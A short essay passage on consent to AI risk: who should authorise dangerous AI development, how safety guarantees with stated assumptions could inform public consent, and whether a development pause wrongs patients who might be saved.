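Saunders suggests that when the danger is worldwide, asking might mean seeking the broadest legitimate authority possible, including from people in other countries and, ideally, the public. At the very least, some of those deciding should have no money or power at stake. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, falls well short of this standard because its leaders hid it from most of Congress.

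People can demand proof of safety without demanding zero risk. The proof can give them an estimate of the risk, which they need before they can give informed consent to it. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, developers would have to state the assumptions behind their safety guarantee, and regulators and the public could challenge those assumptions. Voters might then learn that an AI had at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its specification, and decide to accept that risk.

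Consent is also a problem for the campaigners, because a cancer patient who would die during the pause hasn't agreed to wait. The campaigners can answer that a company that causes extinction kills people, while a pause only fails to save people, and most legal systems treat these very differently. That answer would be harder to defend if a company had an AI that could find the cure and the government forbade anyone to switch it on.
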